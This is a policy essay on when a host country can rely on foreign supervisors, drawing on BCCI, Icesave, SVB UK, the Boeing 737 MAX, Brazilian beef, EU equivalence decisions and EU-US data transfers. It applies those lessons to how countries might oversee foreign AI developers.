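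The Bank of England had an early chance to act against BCCI. The Banking Act 1979, which gave Britain its first statutory system of banking supervision, let the Bank accept a foreign regulator's authorisation of a bank. The Bank had enough doubts about BCCI to grant it only a second-tier licence. An MP quoted Bingham's view that the Bank was "not only entitled but obliged to refuse a licence" if it could not find out how a group did its business. The minister answered that in 1979 nobody had concrete evidence of wrongdoing, BCCI was profitable and Luxembourg had not complained.

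That answer gets the burden of proof wrong. Luxembourg's silence was very weak evidence that BCCI was sound, because Luxembourg could hardly complain about problems it could not see. Bingham thought firm action on BCCI's structure might have prevented part of the fraud or exposed it much earlier, though he accepted that one could only speculate about what would have happened.

### The 1992 Basel standards

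Banking supervisors responded quickly. The Basle Committee's *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* (1992), written by supervisors from the largest Western economies and Japan, sets four conditions:

1. **A capable home authority supervises the whole group.** It receives worldwide figures and checks that they are reliable. It can also block structures that hinder supervision and stop the bank from opening in particular countries.
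2. **Both countries consent.** The home and host authorities must each agree before a bank opens an office abroad.
3. **Information can cross the border.** The home authority has a right to gather it from the bank's foreign offices.
4. **The host can refuse.** If it finds that any of the other conditions is not met, it can restrict the bank or keep it out.

A host does not have to accept the home authority's assurances, and should look at its legal powers, its practices and the two authorities' past dealings. The host can still admit a bank with a weak home supervisor, but then it has to supervise the local business itself. If the usual division of work looks wrong for a particular bank, the two authorities have to agree on another one. An authority that does nothing accepts the usual division and cannot later deny having taken on its share of the work.

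Under the Basel standards, which cover banks, a host should give credit to a home authority that is "actively working" to build the abilities it lacks. This is reasonable for a poor country with a new regulator, but it also lets a host accept supervision that does not exist yet. Reich said of the OTS and AIG, "I think we thought we could grow into that responsibility". The French were applying a separate EU directive, but they faced the same temptation to accept supervision that was not yet in place.

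*Basle Committee minimum standards* (1992), a law journal article, argued that the standards left gaps that banks could use to avoid regulation and did not significantly improve on the old system. By 1996 supervisors had run into enough practical difficulties that a joint group from the committee and offshore centres issued 29 more recommendations (Basle Committee, 1996).

BCCI could hide because no authority had both the duty and the access to see the whole group. An AI developer could split itself up similarly. Tern might train its models in A, keep its safety team in C, give ownership of the model weights to a company in D and sell access from E. A's inspectors could visit the data centre but would not meet the people who decide whether a model is safe. C's inspectors could interview those people but would have no right to see the training records. B, the host, would see only how the finished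 model answers its citizens.

Such a company would have no obvious home country, because it could have its headquarters in one country and make its main safety decisions in another. Google DeepMind has a London headquarters and an American parent because it began as a British company that Google bought, so its structure isn't evidence of an attempt to hide anything. But a host country could reasonably ask which government can see all of DeepMind's safety decisions.

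Bingham wanted EU law to require banks to have their head office and legal seat in the same country. A small host country probably could not make Tern reorganise itself this way, but the host could refuse to rely on anyone else's oversight until one authority can examine Tern's training, safety tests and internal deployment together.

### Ordinary reasons to restructure

Companies often have good reasons for the structures that worry regulators. Congress's panel on AIG quotes the rating agency Standard & Poor's, which in 2004 listed some benefits of a separate financial unit for an insurer. The unit could use capital more efficiently, keep its risks apart from the insurance business, and operate free of "possible regulatory restrictions". Standard & Poor's evidently found avoiding restrictions acceptable, and many companies would call it normal planning.

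Some structures also have historical explanations. AIG set up Financial Products in 1987, long before it had a thrift, and BCCI's structure was in place before Britain had a statutory system of banking supervision. Even a bank that deletes its guarantees might be trying to limit its own losses. If it would really let its London subsidiary fail, American taxpayers are safer and the CFTC has less reason to supervise the swaps.

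AI developers have similar reasons to split their operations across countries. They build data centres where they can get electricity and chips, and open offices where researchers want to live. A local subsidiary can make it easier to pay taxes, employ people and sign contracts with hospitals. Host countries sometimes cause the splits, for instance by requiring a company to store data locally.

A host would therefore struggle to prove a bad motive, but it usually does not need to. It can ask whether control over the risk moved when the paperwork changed. If Fern has its own engineers, can alter the model's safeguards and can shut the model down in B, then B is dealing with a different company and should assess it separately. If Fern has to contact Tern before it can alter the safeguards or shut the model down, B should treat Tern as the provider, regardless of their contracts.

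Under the Basel standards, authorities should review who supervises what whenever a bank's structure or activities change significantly. B could similarly require Tern to give notice before it moves its safety team, transfers ownership of a model's weights or changes which company serves B's customers. Most of the changes reported would be harmless, but B would still need someone with the time to read the notices.

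A rule about control would also be vaguer than a rule about guarantees. A lawyer can quickly check whether a contract contains a guarantee, but could argue for months about who controls a model. B could reduce the uncertainty by publishing the facts it will consider, such as who can change the weights and who can switch the model off. Developers would then try to arrange those facts to suit themselves, but giving up the power to change their own model would be much harder than rewording a contract.

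## Who bore the loss when home oversight failed?

Landsbanki was much simpler to supervise than BCCI. Its head office, managers and main regulator were all in Iceland, and everyone knew which authority was responsible. The British and Dutch governments still had to rescue its customers when it collapsed in October 2008.

### How an Icelandic bank came to hold British savings

Landsbanki began offering online savings accounts to the British public in October 2006, under the name Icesave. The accounts paid high interest, and British deposits peaked at £4.9 billion in January 2008. The bank opened Icesave to Dutch savers in May 2008, and they deposited €1.7 billion in four months. The collapse affected hundreds of thousands of British and Dutch savers, according to EurActiv (2013).

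Iceland is outside the EU but follows its banking rules as a member of the European Economic Area. Its banks could therefore use the EU's "passport" to open branches in other member countries. The home regulator monitored the bank's solvency (whether its assets exceeded its debts). If the bank failed, the home country's deposit guarantee scheme also covered customers of the foreign branches, with a limit of at least €20,000 per customer.

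The EFTA Court's *Judgment of the Court* (2013), which settled the dispute over who should have paid, quotes the reasoning for this arrangement. The guarantee belonged in the home country because the home regulator supervised the bank. In theory, a country that supervised its banks badly would also have to pay for the resulting losses.

The host kept a smaller role. It supervised the branch's liquidity (whether it had enough ready money to meet withdrawals) and could intervene in how the branch treated customers. But Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) had granted Landsbanki a concession, valid until 2011, that left the London branch's liquidity to the parent bank and the Icelandic regulator.

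Landsbanki could have taken the deposits through a British subsidiary, a separate company with its own capital, and it already owned one, Heritable Bank. It chose a branch, which is legally part of the parent, because British rules limited how much a subsidiary could lend to the rest of its group. The Special Investigation Commission's *Deposits in Financial Institutions in Branches Abroad* (2010), part of an inquiry for Iceland's parliament, found that the bank used the Icesave money mainly to repay its own older loans and to make new ones. Its Icelandic rival Kaupthing started its British savings accounts in a branch but soon moved them to a subsidiary, because the British press was asking whether Iceland's guarantee fund could pay depositors.

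### What did Britain and the Netherlands know in 2008?

British regulators and MPs knew a good deal about the risks to Icesave savers. Between February and April, savers withdrew nearly £1 billion from the British accounts, about a fifth of the total. In July *The Times* reported that Iceland's guarantee fund had £88 million to cover deposits of £13.6 billion, and a committee of British MPs discussed the article. By then the FSA had told Landsbanki that the risks to British savers were increasing.

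The Special Investigation Commission published letters and minutes that show how the Icelandic authorities responded to such concerns.

| 2008 | Host authorities | Icelandic authorities |
|---|---|---|
| March | The Bank of England tells Iceland's central bank that it fears mass withdrawals | The central bank answers that the banks' position is "pretty good", and later that month lowers the reserves they must hold against deposits in foreign branches |
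| July | The FSA demands that Landsbanki move Icesave to a British subsidiary and limit its deposits to £5 billion | The regulator doubts that such a limit is in keeping with European law |
| Mid-August | The Dutch central bank wants Landsbanki to stop taking new deposits | The regulator replies that "Landsbanki's business is healthy" |
| August and September | The FSA insists that the subsidiary receive enough good assets to match its deposits | The regulator and a minister ask Britain to give the bank more time |

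The dispute over assets mattered most. If Landsbanki moved £5 billion of deposits to Heritable Bank, it also had to move about a fifth of its own assets there, so that Heritable could repay savers without help from Iceland. Landsbanki wanted until the end of 2010 to move the assets. The commission pointed out that Heritable might have been £2.5 billion short until then, and that Iceland was in effect asking Britain to bear any loss.

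The quality of the assets was also in doubt. A central bank official testified that Landsbanki's chief executive had told him in June that the British would not accept the bank's loans. The official took this to mean that "no-one except perhaps the Icelandic FME would accept this". Britain and the Netherlands were supposed to rely on the FME, the Icelandic regulator, to judge the bank.

The Dutch did less than the British, partly because their central bank believed it had no legal power to stop Landsbanki from taking deposits. A committee working for the Dutch finance ministry later concluded that the central bank did have that power, and the Icelandic commission agreed, provided that Dutch law had implemented the European rules properly. While the authorities talked, Dutch deposits grew from €1.2 billion in late August to €1.7 billion at the end of September.

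Both hosts, though, risked starting a run if they publicly called the bank unsafe. Iceland's central bank argued in August that the FSA's demands seemed "destined to bring about the chain of events" they were meant to prevent. But the risk of a run was also a reason to settle the matter in 2006 or 2007, when Landsbanki could have opened the accounts in a subsidiary without alarming anyone.

### Who paid for Icesave?

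On 6 October 2008 the Icesave websites stopped working. The British government made sure all retail savers got their money back in full. The Dutch government paid up to €100,000 per customer. In Iceland, the government moved domestic deposits to a new bank it had set up, so Icelandic savers kept their accounts. The guarantee fund had still not paid the foreign savers when its last deadline expired in October 2009.

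The EFTA Surveillance Authority, which enforces European Economic Area rules in Iceland, took the country to court for failing to ensure that British and Dutch savers received the guaranteed €20,000. In January 2013 the EFTA Court dismissed the case. It held that the European directive required Iceland to set up a guarantee scheme and supervise it, but did not require the state to pay if the scheme ran out of money in a crisis of this size. Banks were supposed to fund the scheme under the directive, and the Court thought a state guarantee would encourage them to take more risks.

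The Surveillance Authority also argued that Iceland had discriminated by protecting only domestic savers. The Court accepted that domestic and foreign savers had been in comparable positions when the bank failed. But Iceland had moved the domestic deposits before its regulator formally declared that Landsbanki could not repay its customers, so the guarantee never applied to those deposits. The Surveillance Authority had asked only for the €20,000 minimum and had not challenged the transfer. The Court reasoned that paying foreign savers the minimum would not have made them equal to domestic savers, whose whole deposits had moved, so the equal-treatment rule could not require that payment.

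This reasoning may be correct, but it is not much comfort to a host. Iceland could lawfully protect its own depositors and leave foreign depositors to a fund that was far too small. Icelandic law required the fund to hold only about 1 percent of guaranteed deposits.

The final loss was probably much smaller than the amount first paid out. Iceland told the Court that savers and other priority creditors could expect to be repaid in full from the bank's remaining assets. But Britain and the Netherlands had to pay in 2008 and wait to be repaid, and *DutchNews.nl* reported that in 2014 they were still filing claims for up to €3.5 billion.

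The EU has since changed its rules, and states must now ensure that the guarantee covers at least €100,000 per depositor. The Court noted the stronger wording but left open whether it would oblige a state to pay in a crisis as large as Iceland's. Brussels Report notes that Iceland would have to apply the EU's current rules if it joined.

### The bank that sold for £1

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, operated in Britain through a branch from 2012. In 2020 Britain's bank supervisor, the PRA, concluded from the bank's growth plans that it would be too big for a branch by 2022. The bank therefore moved its British business in July 2022 into a subsidiary, SVB UK, which had its own capital and liquidity requirements.

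The parent failed eight months later. It had bought long-dated bonds without protecting itself against rising interest rates, and the bonds lost market value when rates rose. When American customers rushed to withdraw their money, it had to sell assets at a loss greater than its capital could absorb. The Bank of England's *Report under section 79A of the Banking Act 2009* (2024) describes what happened to the subsidiary.

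1. On Friday 10 March 2023, customers withdrew about £2.9 billion from SVB UK, or 30 percent of its deposits. It met every request, but its cash fell from £2.6 billion to £335 million.
2. The American authorities closed the parent that afternoon, British time. At 11 p.m. the Bank of England announced that it intended to put SVB UK into insolvency.
3. Several possible buyers came forward over the weekend. Only HSBC could provide the necessary money, keep services running and do without public support.
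4. At 7 a.m. on Monday the Bank of England sold SVB UK to HSBC for £1. Customers kept all their deposits and could use their accounts as normal.

The price was close to nothing, although on paper SVB UK had £1.4 billion more in assets than in liabilities. The loss fell on its American parent, which owned all the shares and also lost £355 million it had invested in other forms of capital. British taxpayers paid nothing towards the rescue.

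This outcome was largely due to SVB UK being a local subsidiary. It had its own balance sheet, so a buyer could see what it was getting. British law also let the Bank of England sell its shares without the parent's consent, whereas a branch would have had no shares to sell. The PRA also required SVB UK to hold capital against the interest rate risk that ruined its parent.

The rescue of SVB UK also needed a good deal of luck. The bank depended on its parent for technology, including its payment systems, and the Bank of England did not think it could survive alone. Another day of withdrawals like the first Friday's would have used up nearly all its cash and securities. HSBC agreed to buy it only because the government changed a law that separates everyday banking from riskier business, and the American authorities helped to keep the parent's systems available.

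Without HSBC's purchase, SVB UK would have gone into insolvency. The deposit guarantee would have covered only a fairly small share of the bank's deposits. A start-up with £3 million in its account might have been unable to pay its staff that month. Having a separate local company would still have made it easier to work out which assets belonged to British creditors, but it would not have ensured that customers were repaid in full.

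### When must a foreign bank form a British company?

In deciding whether to accept a foreign bank's branch, the PRA considers how many ordinary savers and small companies depend on it. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Additional considerations for the supervision and authorisation of branches* says that the PRA looks at the value and type of accounts as well as the number of customers. DWF, a law firm, summarises how the figures changed in May 2025:

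| Deposits from individuals and small companies | Earlier threshold | Threshold from May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Instant-access or everyday accounts that the British guarantee covers | £100 million | £130 million |
| All deposits that the guarantee covers | £500 million | £650 million |
| Total deposits, including money above the guarantee limit | None | £300 million |

Most of the increases reflect inflation. The last line is new, and UK Finance, the banks' trade association, traces it to the failure of SVB UK. Suppose a foreign bank's London branch holds £90 million of guaranteed deposits for start-ups, plus £400 million above the guarantee limit, all in instant-access accounts. The £400 million would hardly count towards the older thresholds, although it is the money depositors are most likely to withdraw in a panic. Under the new threshold, the PRA would expect the bank to form a subsidiary.

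The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) treats these figures as indicators and can decide differently for a particular bank. According to its *SS5/21* (2021), the PRA still expects a small branch to provide information about risks in the wider group, and it expects cooperation from the home supervisor.

A size limit on reliance would be useful for AI too. Country B might accept A's oversight of Tern while a few thousand people use its model, then require more once B's hospitals depend on it. The threshold should be based on what B would lose if the model failed, as the new British figure is based on deposits the guarantee doesn't cover. Tern's revenue in B could be a poor measure, since a hospital may pay very little for a model it uses for every patient.

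A local subsidiary would protect B less well than SVB UK protected British depositors. B could require Tern's subsidiary to hold insurance or cash to compensate people harmed by the model. But B could not expect the subsidiary to repair a dangerous model if all the engineers worked in A, and a subsidiary would probably not have kept Anthropic's models running through the US export directive of June 2026. SVB UK had the same weakness, because it held its capital in Britain but relied on systems located elsewhere.

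### Boeing's new flight software

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified Boeing's 737 MAX airliner in March 2017. Foreign authorities then "validated" the American certificate, which normally means examining selected features of the aircraft and accepting the FAA's findings on the rest. But Boeing employees had made some of those findings. American law lets the FAA delegate approvals to a manufacturer's employees, and it had delegated many of the approvals for the MAX to a unit inside Boeing.

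The aircraft had new software called MCAS, which could push the nose down if a sensor indicated that the plane was pointing up too steeply. The software relied on one sensor at a time. On a Lion Air flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, faulty sensor readings repeatedly triggered MCAS, and the pilots lost control. The crashes killed 346 people.

The FAA then invited NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to examine how it had certified the aircraft's flight controls. The foreign authorities were those of Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, Indonesia, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Christopher Hart, a former head of the American accident investigation board, chaired the group, which was called the Joint Authorities Technical Review and reported in October 2019.

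The review found that the certification documents Boeing gave the FAA contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete function. Boeing had described parts of it in separate documents, which went to different groups of officials, and had not updated some of these documents when it changed the design. FAA staff knew MCAS existed but did not know enough to judge it independently. The reviewers thought staff who understood it fully would probably have asked for a closer examination, because it used the aircraft's tail in a new way.

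The reviewers also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who approved designs on the FAA's behalf. The FAA office that supervised this work had a few dozen staff, while Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people. The reviewers accepted delegation in principle, but wanted the FAA to make sure that these employees could work without pressure and speak openly with FAA engineers.

A foreign authority that accepted the FAA's certificate was therefore relying on the FAA, which was relying on Boeing. Relying on another organization might have been reasonable at each step if that organization had closely examined the MCAS software, but it seems that nobody outside Boeing did.

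### What did other regulators check for themselves?

After regulators withdrew their trust and grounded the MAX, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency told the FAA that it would approve Boeing's design changes itself, without delegating that decision. It also did its own design review, which went beyond MCAS to the rest of the flight control system, the cockpit warnings and how crews would respond to them. European pilots flew their own tests in September 2020.

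Canada also reviewed the design and sent its own test pilots. Brazilian, Canadian and European officials then joined the FAA in a simulator near London to assess the new crew training.

These checks led to some rules that differed from the FAA's. When a sensor fails, a device that shakes the pilot's controls can go off falsely and distract the crew. Europe and Canada let pilots disconnect it by pulling a circuit breaker, but the FAA did not. Europe also temporarily barred the MAX from using its autopilot for certain high-precision landings, and Boeing agreed to develop another way to cross-check the sensors.

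The FAA's second review was far more thorough than the first, and the foreign authorities agreed with most of it. They could disagree about the details because they had kept enough engineers and test pilots to take over the work, which most countries had not. Passengers in countries without such experts had to rely on Europe or Canada to notice what the FAA had missed.

### Do home authorities care less about harm abroad?

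A home authority has to answer to its own public and listen to its own industry. When it weighs a precaution, it may count the full cost to a domestic company but leave out much of the benefit, which goes to foreigners.

Suppose A's safety agency could delay Tern's new model by three months. The delay would cost Tern $200 million, and would prevent expected harm worth $100 million in A and $900 million in other countries. An agency that counted only harm in A would let the release go ahead, although the delay would do five times as much good as it cost. More generally, let *c* be the cost of a precaution to the home country, *h* the harm it prevents there and *f* the harm it prevents abroad. Interests conflict when:

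*h* < *c* < *h* + *f*

Outside that range, an authority that cares only about its own country would still make the right decision, provided it knows the figures.

Icesave fits this argument fairly well. The Icelandic regulator mostly presented Landsbanki's case to the British, and when the bank failed, Iceland protected deposits at home first. But Iceland had a great deal to lose too. By March 2009, 93 percent of its commercial banking sector had failed. Its failure to move Icesave into a subsidiary also looks more like neglect than selfishness. Icelandic officials wanted the move, which would have taken most of the liability off their guarantee fund, but no ministry or agency took charge of it. Several officials told the Special Investigation Commission that this was another authority's job.

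The 737 MAX is a harder case for the argument. American airlines flew more than 70 of the nearly 390 in service when the second aircraft crashed, so American passengers faced the same faulty software every day. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX might have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the problem. If American airlines kept flying a fifth of the aircraft, about three of those accidents would have been theirs. Even for Americans alone, preventing three crashes was worth far more than the cost of a software change. The FAA still let the aircraft fly with a warning to pilots while Boeing worked on a fix.

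Misaligned interests therefore can't be the whole explanation. Before the first crash, the FAA didn't know enough to see that its own public was in danger, because the people who understood the software worked for Boeing and described it in pieces. After the crash, it knew much more but misjudged how well pilots would cope. Pressure to help an important American manufacturer may have contributed to both mistakes, but an authority without that pressure could have made them too.

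Harm abroad can also hurt the home country. The crashes cost Boeing many billions of dollars and damaged the FAA's reputation, so both had strong selfish reasons to protect Indonesian and Ethiopian passengers. But these losses came later and seemed uncertain while Boeing was trying to deliver aircraft on time.

The European deposit rules were meant to make the home country bear the cost of failure from the start, but they failed because the fund was nearly empty. A host that wants the same protection should find out whether the money exists. B could require Tern to keep the money in B.

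Money would not solve the FAA's problem. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon endangers A's residents as well as B's, so B can reasonably expect A's agency to care about that danger. But B would still need to ask whether the agency had examined the whole system, including its safeguards and the tools it can use, or only read Tern's separate descriptions of each part.

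## How has recognition been withdrawn, and at what cost?

A host can stop relying on the home authority if it finds that the authority has missed something important. Regulators of meat, aircraft, credit ratings, share trading and personal data have all stopped recognizing some foreign oversight. Some did so because people were in danger, and others because foreign rules had fallen behind, a government wanted something in return, or courts required it.

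### Brazilian beef

On 22 June 2017, the United States suspended imports of raw beef from Brazil. FSIS still accepted Brazilian pork and cooked, dried and canned beef. Brazil had offered to stop shipments from five plants itself, according to Food Ingredients First, but the United States instead banned raw beef from all Brazilian plants.

FSIS's *Final Followup Report of an Audit Conducted in Brazil* (2020) records that 20.2 million pounds of Brazilian raw beef reached American inspectors between December 2016 and the suspension, or about 3 million pounds a month. At that rate, the suspension prevented nearly 100 million pounds of exports. Over the three years to November 2019, Brazil sent the United States 270 million pounds of other meat.

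Brazil had to satisfy American auditors before it could return, and it failed the first time. In June 2019 the auditors visited seven beef slaughterhouses. Inspection after slaughter was too weak at three of them to keep contaminated carcasses out, and five had poor control of the tissues that can carry mad cow disease. Two government laboratories did not always test entire beef samples for dangerous *E. coli*.

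Brazil then replaced about 83 memoranda and circulars on American requirements with a single document, and retrained the government vets permanently assigned to the exporting plants. In January 2020 the auditors came back, visited eight of the 28 approved plants and found that Brazil had fixed the problems. The ban ended on 21 February 2020, after 32 months, but only for meat from cattle slaughtered from that day on.

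The campaign group Food & Water Watch had asked FSIS in December 2017 to remove Brazil from the list of approved countries, arguing that inspecting every Brazilian shipment undermined a system meant to rely on foreign inspectors. FSIS (2020) answered that heavier checks are a normal response to deficiencies in a country's inspection system, and that it reduces them once the country corrects the deficiencies. It had already returned checks on Brazilian pork to routine levels. The group was partly right, because a host that inspects every shipment is no longer relying on foreign inspectors. But the heavier checks gave FSIS an option between trusting Brazil and banning it.

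### The 737 MAX

An Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019. According to the research firm CAPA, aviation regulators customarily waited for the authority that first approved an aircraft to act before grounding it themselves. China broke with this custom by grounding the 737 MAX on 11 March. Chinese airlines had 97 of the aircraft, but FlightGlobal notes that people could still attribute the decision to politics.

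On 12 March, after several European countries had acted alone, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency suspended the Boeing 737 MAX across the EU. The order took effect that day and also covered foreign airlines flying into Europe. Canada followed the next morning. Fortune (2019) reported early that day that American regulators still supported the aircraft, but the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded it within hours.

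Foreign regulators could act this fast because they did not first have to prove the FAA had done its job badly. EASA called its order a precaution. Two similar crashes in five months were enough reason to ground the aircraft, while investigators took until October to judge the FAA's work.

The 737 MAX's return to service was much slower. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) lists the steps, including new software that uses two flight computers at once, and dates the end of the American grounding to 18 November 2020. According to AirlineRatings' *European safety agency gives green light to 737 MAX*, EASA had set four conditions of its own within days of grounding the aircraft: it had to approve the design changes, it had to finish its own review, pilots had to be trained, and investigators had to understand both accidents well enough.

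About 20 EASA experts worked on the 737 MAX for about 20 months, according to EASA (2020). If they worked full time, that equals about 33 years of work by one expert. EASA cleared the aircraft in January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA.

Some of the trust lost in American oversight did not return when the 737 MAX resumed flying. EASA's director, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament that his agency had become less and less involved in American projects under a 2011 agreement with the United States. AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021) reports that EASA would now judge American aircraft more independently. Countries with fewer experts also changed which regulator they followed. Reuters' *As regulators prepare to weigh in on 737 MAX, FAA's global dominance fades* reports that Australia's regulator said it would take EASA's position into account, and that some analysts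 feared China might use its own approval as a bargaining chip with Washington.

### Credit ratings

European banks can use credit ratings for certain regulatory purposes only if the agency that issued them meets EU requirements. The law firm A&O Shearman describes three ways to do so: the agency can register in the EU, have its ratings endorsed there, or obtain a certificate if the EU considers its home country's rules equivalent. In 2012 the EU accepted nine jurisdictions as equivalent. It later tightened its own rules, and on 29 July 2019 it repealed its equivalence decisions for Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada and Singapore, which had not matched the changes.

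The EU had never repealed an equivalence decision before, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2019). It kept its decisions for Hong Kong, Japan, Mexico and the United States. In the same announcement it recognised Australia's and Singapore's rules on financial benchmarks, so it was unlikely to be punishing those two countries.

The repeals seem to have done almost no harm. Rating agencies from Japan, Mexico and the United States had obtained certificates, but A&O Shearman names none from the five countries that lost their status. Singapore's financial authority said in a statement (Mondo Visione, 2019) that nothing would change for Singapore's rating agencies because they already used endorsement, in which a related company in the EU vouches for the rating.

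Valdis Dombrovskis, then a Commission vice-president, called the decision "some kind of a precedent for monitoring adherence" in an interview quoted in MercoPress' *EU warns Argentina and Brazil on credit agencies ratings regulations* (2019). The derivatives industry was more worried about what the repeals implied for Britain, which was about to leave the EU and would need its own equivalence decisions, according to FIA's *European Commission equivalence moves raise market access concerns* (2019).

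### Swiss shares

Since January 2018, EU investment firms have had to trade EU-traded shares either in the EU or on a foreign exchange that the EU recognises. The EU recognised Swiss exchanges only for short periods. When the last period ended on 30 June 2019, the EU let recognition lapse, although Swiss exchange rules had not become worse. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, explains that the Commission was frustrated because Switzerland would not commit to a broad agreement on its relations with the EU.

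Switzerland had prepared a countermeasure, and used it on 1 July. Foreign exchanges needed Swiss permission to trade Swiss shares, and Switzerland stopped giving it to exchanges in the EU. Besides retaliating, this kept European customers in Zurich. Suppose a fund manager in Paris wanted shares in a Swiss drug company. If EU exchanges had still traded those shares, the European rule would have required her to buy them there. Because no EU exchange traded them, the rule no longer applied, and she could buy in Zurich.

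According to *The only game in town* (McDowell, 2020), more than 300 shares disappeared from EU exchanges, which had handled about 30 percent of trading in Swiss shares. Nearly all of that business moved to SIX, the main Swiss exchange. Its chief executive called July 2019 an excellent month, with trading volumes up 26 percent (Swissinfo, *No sign of fall-out from EU spat, Swiss stock exchange chief says*).

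Investors' costs are more disputed. The trading firm Virtu found that smaller Swiss shares had become about 20 percent more expensive to trade. SIX published figures showing that by September the spread, the gap between buying and selling prices, was slightly narrower than before. Neither was neutral, since Virtu was one of the most active traders in Europe and SIX had just gained most of its rivals' business.

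A later academic study is more convincing because it compared Swiss shares with German ones, which the dispute did not affect. Markets Media's *Plato Publishes Research on Fragmentation & Market Quality* (2025) summarises the results:

| Shares | Change in spread | Change in the amount on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss, where EU exchanges had competed hardest on price | 23 percent wider | 33 percent less |
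| Other Swiss | 5 percent wider | 17 percent less |
| German | About 5 percent wider | 7 percent less |

The damage therefore fell mainly on the shares for which the EU exchanges had been most useful. Loyens & Loeff's *Look back* notes that Swiss companies also could no longer legally list on both a Swiss and an EU exchange, or pay for an EU takeover entirely in their own shares.

Britain recognised Swiss exchanges in February 2021, after leaving the EU, and trading in Swiss shares returned to London. The EU never renewed its recognition. It revised its trading rule instead, so Switzerland dropped the countermeasure against EU exchanges on 1 May 2025. SIF's *Measure to protect Swiss stock exchange infrastructure* (2025), from the Swiss government office for international finance, adds that Switzerland is still seeking equivalence.

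### Personal data

The EU's Court of Justice has twice struck down the European Commission's approval of American data protection, ending Safe Harbor in October 2015 and its replacement, Privacy Shield, in July 2020. The Commission has never withdrawn its approval itself. WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) attributes both rulings to American surveillance and the lack of adequate redress, which meant the protection was not "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. Neither ruling gave companies a transition period.

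Data kept flowing anyway, because EU law offers other routes. A company can use standard contractual clauses, which are pre-approved contract terms that commit the foreign recipient to protect the data. A multinational can use binding corporate rules. The law also exempts some necessary transfers, such as those for booking a hotel abroad.

The 2020 ruling made the contracts harder to use, because a company that relied on them had to assess for itself whether American law would let the recipient keep its promises. A clinic in Lyon, for example, had to answer a question that the Commission had just got wrong for the second time. This lasted almost three years, until the Commission approved the EU-US Data Privacy Framework on 10 July 2023.

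Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the new framework. The court rejected all his claims on 3 September 2025, and he appealed to the Court of Justice on 31 October. He disputes whether the American body that hears Europeans' complaints about surveillance is an independent court (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case C-703/25 P*, 2025). He also argues that American agencies should need permission before they collect data in bulk. The General Court had accepted review by judges afterwards as sufficient.

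The appeal was still pending in November 2026. By then the framework had another problem, because EU law requires independent oversight of data protection and the US Supreme Court had ruled on 29 June, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, that the president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without giving a reason. The FTC enforces companies' promises under the framework. In *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, Max Schrems's organisation, noyb, counted 259 places where the EU's decision relies on the FTC and called for an orderly withdrawal. In *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*, Talus (2026), the head of the board of European data protection authorities, asked the Commission to assess the ruling's effect on its decision.

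The Commission shows no sign of withdrawing recognition. *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reports that a Commission official said in November that it was still assessing the ruling but would "continue to defend the system". She pointed out that the ruling mainly concerns companies' use of data, not government surveillance. Her American counterpart argued that the FTC can still enforce the same promises. IAPP also published an opinion piece arguing that the body that hears surveillance complaints survives the ruling.

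These points about what the FTC can do are reasonable, but they don't address the objection about its independence. The European Commission's decision states that the president can remove FTC commissioners only for reasons such as neglect of duty, which is no longer true. Schrems is preparing a case that would bring this before the judges, who may decide that it does not matter enough to end the framework.

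### Notice, fallbacks and costs

| Withdrawal | Notice | Fallback | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian raw beef, 2017 | None for the ban itself, but three months of heavier checks came first | Beef from other countries | About 3 million pounds of Brazilian exports a month |
| 737 MAX in Europe, 2019 | Hours | Other aircraft | Nearly two years without the MAX, and some 20 experts to review it |
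| Credit ratings, 2019 | Mattered little, because the fallback was already in use | Endorsement by a company in the EU | Almost none for Singapore's agencies |
| Swiss exchanges, 2019 | Six months, through a fixed expiry date | Trading in Zurich | Spreads 23 percent wider for the worst-affected shares |
| Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, 2015 and 2020 | None, although the lawsuits took years | Contracts and binding corporate rules | Legal work for each company, and years of uncertainty |

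Having a fallback seems to have mattered more than having advance notice. Companies that sent data to America had no transition period, but they could sign a contract instead. The airlines had other aircraft, but seldom enough spares to replace a whole fleet.

### Does the threat of withdrawal discipline the home country?

Brazil is the best evidence that withdrawing recognition gets a home country to change its oversight. When the United States only threatened to withdraw recognition, Brazil offered to suspend five plants. Brazil made the specific changes to inspection that the United States wanted only after it had lost the trade, and those changes took more than two years.

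The United States also changed its surveillance safeguards after the 2020 ruling, creating the complaints body that Latombe now disputes. It did so by executive order, which a later president can revoke. So a home country under pressure may choose the concession that is easiest to reverse.

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX a day after Europe did. Foreign pressure may have contributed, but the timing can't prove it because evidence from the crash was arriving in the same days. EASA's later influence is clearer, because Boeing agreed to further safety improvements at EASA's insistence while the company still needed European approval.

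The other two cases count against the claim. Five countries accepted the loss of their credit-rating status, probably because their agencies did not need it. Switzerland had a lot to lose but still responded with a countermeasure. The EU wanted a political agreement from it, and improving its exchange rules would not have met that demand.

The threat of withdrawing recognition seems to work when the home country would lose something valuable, knows exactly what to fix, and can fix it without giving up something it values more.

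### Do dependent hosts dare to withdraw?

The Commission's behaviour over American data suggests that host countries often don't withdraw recognition when doing so would hurt them. More than 3,700 organisations take part in the Data Privacy Framework, and The Hague Insider's *Could a US Supreme Court ruling bring down the EU-US Data Privacy Framework?* (2026) describes thousands of European organisations that rely on American cloud providers. The Commission has defended three successive arrangements with the United States. By contrast, it repealed the credit-rating decisions when hardly anyone would notice, and let the Swiss decision lapse when it expected Switzerland to suffer more than the EU.

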